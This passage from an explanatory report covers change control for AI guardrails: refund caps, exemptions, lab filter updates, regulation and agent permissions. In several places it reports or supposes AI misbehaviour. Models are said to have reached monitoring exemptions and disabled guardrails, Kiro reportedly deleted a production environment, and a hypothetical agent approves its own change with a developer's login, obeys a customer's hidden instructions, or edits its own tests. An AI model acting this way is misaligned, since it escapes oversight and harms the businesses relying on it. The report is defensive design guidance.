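The shop's servers could also repeat the DNS servers' mistake if each one stopped paying refunds whenever it lost contact with the policy store. A short failure of the store would then stop every refund. The servers could instead keep using the last known good policy for a few hours, raise an alarm, and pass refunds to staff only if the store was still unreachable after that. A longer wait lets refunds continue during longer failures, but it also gives anyone deliberately blocking a tighter policy more time under the old one.

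### Tighten quickly, loosen slowly

In an emergency, many teams could reasonably let restrictions take effect at once but still put any relaxation through every test. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the reasoning is that people notice a mistaken restriction sooner than a mistaken permission.

OpenAI did much the same with a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had not captured. It then built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This is a favourable case for the rule, because only OpenAI's internal users lost access during the pause.

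A hurried restriction does more harm in a public service. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which 50 are attempts at fraud. It rushes out a filter that blocks 95% of the fraud attempts and 2% of everyone else. That stops about 48 fraud attempts a day and about 2,000 honest customers, some of whom may be trying to report a stolen card. The shop might accept that for an afternoon if each fraud costs thousands of dollars, but probably not for a month.

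A restriction can also take down the whole service, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a quick change made to support a security fix. The fast lane therefore has to keep the checks that take seconds. If a restriction breaks something, the shop should be able to return quickly to the exact previous policy, even though this loosens the rules. That policy has already passed its tests, and waiting for another hour-long test would prolong the outage. The exception is a policy that the shop has withdrawn as unsafe.

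Software can prove that a new cap or set of permissions is tighter than the old one, but it cannot do this for a system prompt. A sentence added to make an agent stricter may make it more lenient in some conversations, so the fast lane should accept only updates that software can prove to be tighter. If a prompt is causing harm, the shop can remove a tool or pass conversations to staff while it tests a new prompt.

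Even a proven restriction may only move the problem to another action. If the shop blocks refunds but lets the agent issue unlimited store credit, a fraudster can ask for store credit instead.

An emergency may also justify loosening a rule, such as raising the cap to $300 for a day after a botched delivery. The shop could let one engineer tighten the rules alone but require two to loosen them, and never let anyone raise the cap above the $500 ceiling.

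The direction of the change also affects what should happen when an override expires. If a temporary increase to $300 ends automatically, the cap returns to $100 and the worst result is some delay. If a temporary reduction ends automatically, the old loophole reopens, possibly overnight. A restriction should therefore have a review date, when someone must decide whether to keep it. Without that date it could easily become permanent, since the customers it turns away may shop elsewhere rather than complain.

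### Exemptions

Break-glass covers a single emergency, whereas an exemption excuses someone from a rule for weeks or years. There are often good reasons for an exemption, for example that monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI's monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company facing that cost has a reason to exempt work it considers harmless.

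An exemption can cover more than its author intended. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that stronger models could reach a monitoring exemption meant for weaker ones, and that it was working towards automatically stopping any workload without a valid safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, still treats safety cases as an aspiration, because it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. An automatic stop would at least block workloads that had no safety case, but its value would depend on how carefully someone examined the arguments.

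The enforcement point should decide whether an exemption applies using facts that the caller cannot change. If callers can mark their own requests as exempt, as with the Kubernetes label `exempt: true`, anyone who knows the label can use the exemption. The exemption should also list what it covers, such as "model A and model B", because one written for "every model except C" would also cover a stronger model that arrives next year. For example, the shop might let its furniture agent refund up to $400 on furniture orders only, with the server reading the order type from the order database instead of the agent's message.

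Every exemption also needs an owner who can explain why it exists. It is better to list the owner by role, such as head of furniture, than by name, because people change jobs. When the role is vacant, the exemption should pass to the manager it reports to. That manager may never have heard of the exemption, and so is well placed to ask whether anyone still needs it.

Expiry dates keep the number of exemptions manageable. If the shop grants two a month and none expires, it will have 72 after three years. If each lasts three months and nobody renews it, about six will be in force at any time, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. If the owners renew half of the expiring exemptions each time, the average exemption lasts six months and the number settles at about 12. A renewal should require the owner to give the reason again, because exemptions would accumulate again if owners could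 renew them all with one click.

The server should check the expiry date each time it applies the exemption. Owners need a warning a week or two ahead, and the exemption should expire on a weekday morning. If the furniture agent's limit drops to $100 at midnight on a Saturday, a customer may be the first to find out, and whoever is on call will be tempted to use the break-glass procedure.

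## Change management at AI labs and deployers

Every exemption at the shop has an owner on staff. But the model belongs to an AI lab, which can change how the refund agent behaves without editing the shop's policy store.

### Who controls what

The lab trains the model and decides when to retire it. It also runs its own filters, which most customers cannot turn off, and writes the system prompt for its own apps. The shop controls its agent's prompt, tools, permissions and exemptions, along with any optional filters it rents from a cloud company.

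A lab's filters can be the main difference between two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The table suggests a division of duties. The first three rows are for the lab and the rest are for the shop.

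| Change | Proposer | Approver | Required validation | Evidence kept | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model team | Head of safety | Full safety tests with the filters on | Test results, system card | Deployers, well before the old version retires |
| Provider-level filter | Safeguards team | Someone outside that team | Old and new filters on the same attacks and harmless requests | Filter version, both error rates | Deployers |
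| Lab's own system prompt | Product team | A second team | Paired tests on every model that receives the prompt | Digest, test results | Users, if they would notice |
| Switch to another model | Developer | Agent's owner | The shop's whole test suite | Model version, test results | Support staff |
| Shop's prompt | Developer | Colleague who knows the customers | Paired tests | Commit, digest, test results | Support staff |
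| Refund cap or tool permission | Support manager or developer | Finance manager, for any increase | Comparison with the old rule and the fixed ceiling | Old and new values, reason | Finance and support |
| Optional filter | Developer | Agent's owner | Stored scores, plus a reading of messages that would newly pass | Old and new settings | Support staff |
| Exemption | Team that wants it | Owner of the rule | Tests with the exemption active | Reason, owner, expiry date | Whoever monitors the agent |

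### How a lab changes a filter after release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier (a small AI system that flags risky requests) detects such a question, a less capable model answers it instead. In the launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards stricter than ideal and said it aimed to refine them after launch to reduce false alarms.

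Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company updated its biology classifier that August. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed questions from blocked ones, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research questions. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

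This order of work is sensible and includes validation before release. But the 85% measures only how much less the new classifier blocks. The announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, barely covers how such a change should be approved. It commits the company to keeping classifiers for chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as" its first generation, and to maintaining equal or stronger measures over time. This sets a limit, much like the shop's $500 ceiling. Anthropic could turn it into an approval test by running each new classifier and the original against the same attacks, and rejecting the new one if it did worse.

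The policy's sections on mitigations, reporting and governance do not require this or any other test before a filter update goes live. They rely instead on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company must either keep its practices in line with the latest report or record noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. That sentence excludes temporary changes, although an attacker could exploit a filter being off for even a weekend.

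A change can also go unreported for a long time. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic changed a filter just after the first report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

Changing the policy document is harder than changing a filter. Anthropic's board must approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect. The policy makes one officer responsible for approving "relevant" deployment decisions, which might include a major filter change. It also requires an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers the company's reports valuable for transparency, though they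 "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Non-binding plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in its policy's history, went further in some respects. They described quickly retraining, validating and testing classifiers whenever someone found a new way around them. If a fix would take too long, staff could strengthen the model's prompt in the meantime. The plans would also have required provenance records for software packages and review of production code, but they did not apply those controls to a classifier's threshold or list of exempt users.

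Better tests may now make a gate more practical. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was for the system to match or exceed all the bounty participants together, and Anthropic recorded it as complete in October. A months-long bounty can't be run before every filter update, but an automated attack presumably could be.

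In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

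This pause applies failing closed to a whole product, and it kept Anthropic from launching some models. The statement covers new models, but it does not specify the standard or whether later filter updates on released models must meet it. The pause may also put pressure on the people who test the improved classifiers, because a pass would let the company start selling the models. That is a good reason for the approver to come from outside the safeguards team.

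### Changes the deployer did not make

Many providers let a customer request a particular version of a model, often by a date in its name. This is called version pinning. It prevents the provider from replacing the model that the customer's prompt runs on until the provider retires that version, but the provider can still change its filters.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (Paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less intelligent after a period off the market. An outside benchmarking company found that the model's weights had not changed but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The post also reports that cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

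A fallback can weaken the deployer's own guardrails too. The shop may have tested its prompt only on the model it pays for, but when a filter fires, another model receives the prompt. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The shop should therefore run its test suite on both models.

Even a welcome filter change can cause problems. Suppose a clinic uses Fable 5 to explain lab results. Before August, many of its patients' questions probably went to the weaker model, and the clinic may have adjusted its prompt to suit that model's answers. After the update, Fable 5 answered far more of the questions itself, but the prompt may still have been tuned for the weaker model. Users had a different problem before the update, when some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude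 Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Customers can respond to a filter only if they can tell it has fired. At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards that silently reduced its abilities for people developing advanced AI models. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch.

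The shop should ask its provider for advance notice of new filters, changed fallback models and retirement dates. A lab can reasonably keep some details private, since describing a new filter could help people evade it, and it may need to close a dangerous gap the same day. But a notice with the filter's version number, subject and start date reveals little. Better still, the lab could let customers send test traffic through the new filter for a week before it goes live.

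Small customers may not get such terms, so they need to test repeatedly. Suppose the shop sends the live model 200 harmless messages each night, drawn at random from last month's conversations. Normally about 1% of them trigger a refusal or a fallback, so the shop expects two a night. If it raises an alarm at seven or more, it will get a false alarm about once every eight months. If a filter change increases the rate to 5%, the chance of an alarm on the first night is about 88%.

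This test detects filters that have become stricter. To detect one that has become looser, the shop would have to send requests that the filter should block, and a provider might mistake these for abuse and suspend the account. The shop should get permission first or leave that test to the lab.

The shop also can't undo a lab's change. It can switch to another model that has already passed its tests, or have staff handle refunds. Keeping a second model ready means running every prompt test on both models, which is probably manageable for a shop with one agent.

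### What laws and standards require

A rule can demand a technical gate or only a document. Most of the rules that apply to AI companies demand documents.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires for a change | Gate or document |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-3 | US federal agencies, and companies whose contracts demand it | Review, approval and records | Mostly documents; a gate for the most sensitive systems |
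| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-5 | The same | Enforced limits on who can make changes | Gate on people |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-14 | Organisations that adopt it | A valid signature before installation | Gate on the change |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Labs that signed it | A new risk assessment if a change undermines the old one | Document, sometimes due before release |
| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | Providers of high-risk systems | A new conformity assessment | Mostly documents |
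| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A report with each new or substantially modified model | Document |

SP 800-53, published by the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security controls for computer systems in general. One of them, CM-3, requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it controls, consider the security effects of each proposed change, and record its decision. For moderately sensitive systems, the organisation must also test changes before completing them. For the most sensitive systems, it must also use software to block changes until the designated people approve them.

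CM-5 would limit which accounts can edit the refund cap, but it would not stop an authorised manager from typing an extra zero. CM-14 comes closest to the signed policies described earlier. However, it is not in any of NIST's standard sets of controls, and it protects a policy bundle only if the organisation includes the bundle in its list of covered software.

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A lab that signs it gives regulators a report on why a model's risks are acceptable. If the lab deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines that reasoning, it has to finish a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. The Code lists input and output filters as possible safety measures, but it is less clear that retraining a separate filter counts as changing the model.

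Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For example, if a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its assessment covers score thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, setting the threshold to 0.7 would be a planned change. Lowering it to 0.3 might require a new assessment, and a customer who did this could take on the provider's legal duties.

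For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so this rule may never apply to the shop.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and a filter update might never count as such a change. But the law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a lab that wrote a required check for filter updates into its framework could break the law by skipping it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate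 documents.

None of these rules would prevent the shop's database administrator from changing the cap by hand unless the shop also built the gate.

### Agents that write or approve changes

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused outages at AWS. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the newspaper's four sources blamed two outages on engineers who let Kiro make changes without oversight. In the December 2025 outage, which lasted 13 hours, Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reports that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

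Amazon rejected this account and attributed the December disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". However, The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that a second incident of some kind did occur.

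Both accounts agree that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, the agent used them, and nobody stopped the action. Those permissions were in effect part of the agent's guardrail policy, so the case is relevant to AI agents even if the cause is called a permissions error. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents.

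Review depends on the proposer and the approver being different people. Suppose a shop developer, Alice, asks an agent to fix a complaint about refused refunds. The agent uses its own account to propose a $400 refund cap. If it can also use Alice's login, it can approve the proposal as Alice. The repository then records an author and an approver, and the change is merged even though no person has read it.

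A customer could exploit the same arrangement by hiding instructions to raise the cap in a complaint. If the agent obeyed them, the customer would be using Alice's power to approve changes. If the agent had a separate account that could only propose changes, it could still write a bad edit, but a person would have to accept it.

The agent should therefore have only the permissions that Alice and its own role both have, and its role should never include approval. It also must not be able to edit the tests, the list of approvers or the exemptions. Otherwise it could remove a requirement instead of meeting it, perhaps just because that was the quickest way to finish the task.

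A second agent can review the first one's work, but if both run on the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes. Letting the reviewing agent reject changes is safer than letting its approval replace a person's, because an extra veto can delay a good change but can't let through a bad one that the other checks would have stopped.

The volume of edits is a harder problem. If agents propose 60 policy edits a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. A tired reviewer would probably start approving edits without reading them. The organization can limit how many edits an agent may propose, and let software approve changes to caps and permissions when it can prove they are tighter than before. People would then read the prompt changes and anything that loosens a rule.

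### A minimum for a small shop

A business with three employees will not run signing services, transparency logs and staged releases. It can do without much of these because it doesn't have a thousand servers or a dozen teams editing the policy. It could protect its refund agent with six measures.

1. Keep the prompt, the refund cap and the list of tools in one repository, and turn off editing anywhere else.
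2. Give write access to the live policy to one release script. The owner keeps the administrator's password for emergencies, and any use of it sends an email to a colleague.
3. Have the script reject a cap above $100 or an unfamiliar tool, then run 60 saved conversations, including attempted fraud. If any of them fails, the old policy stays.
4. Require a second person to approve any change to the prompt and any increase in what the agent may do. The agent has no account that can approve.
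5. Set a total of $1,000 a day for the agent's refunds in the payment system, under a login that the release script does not have.
6. Every night, try a $50 refund and a $150 refund on a test account, and send the owner an email if either result is wrong or the test did not run.

Someone who knows the shop's systems could probably set this up in a few days. A release might then take ten minutes, and 60 short conversations with a model should cost a few dollars at most.

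The tests are weak, because sixty clean results show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. The daily limit partly compensates by capping losses from any mistake or attack the tests miss at $1,000 a day. If the shop could not survive that loss for the few days it might take to notice, it should lower the limit before spending money on better tests.

A sole trader has no second person to approve changes, so the release script could instead hold any prompt change or increase until the next morning and ask the owner to confirm it then. This would give the owner a chance to notice a mistake such as an extra zero, but it would not stop a dishonest owner.

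Once the shop runs several servers, each one should report the digest of its policy. If another team gains the ability to edit the rules, the shop should replace the password in the owner's drawer with a proper break-glass procedure. A new tool that can spend money needs its own daily limit from the first day, since the $1,000 limit covers only refunds.
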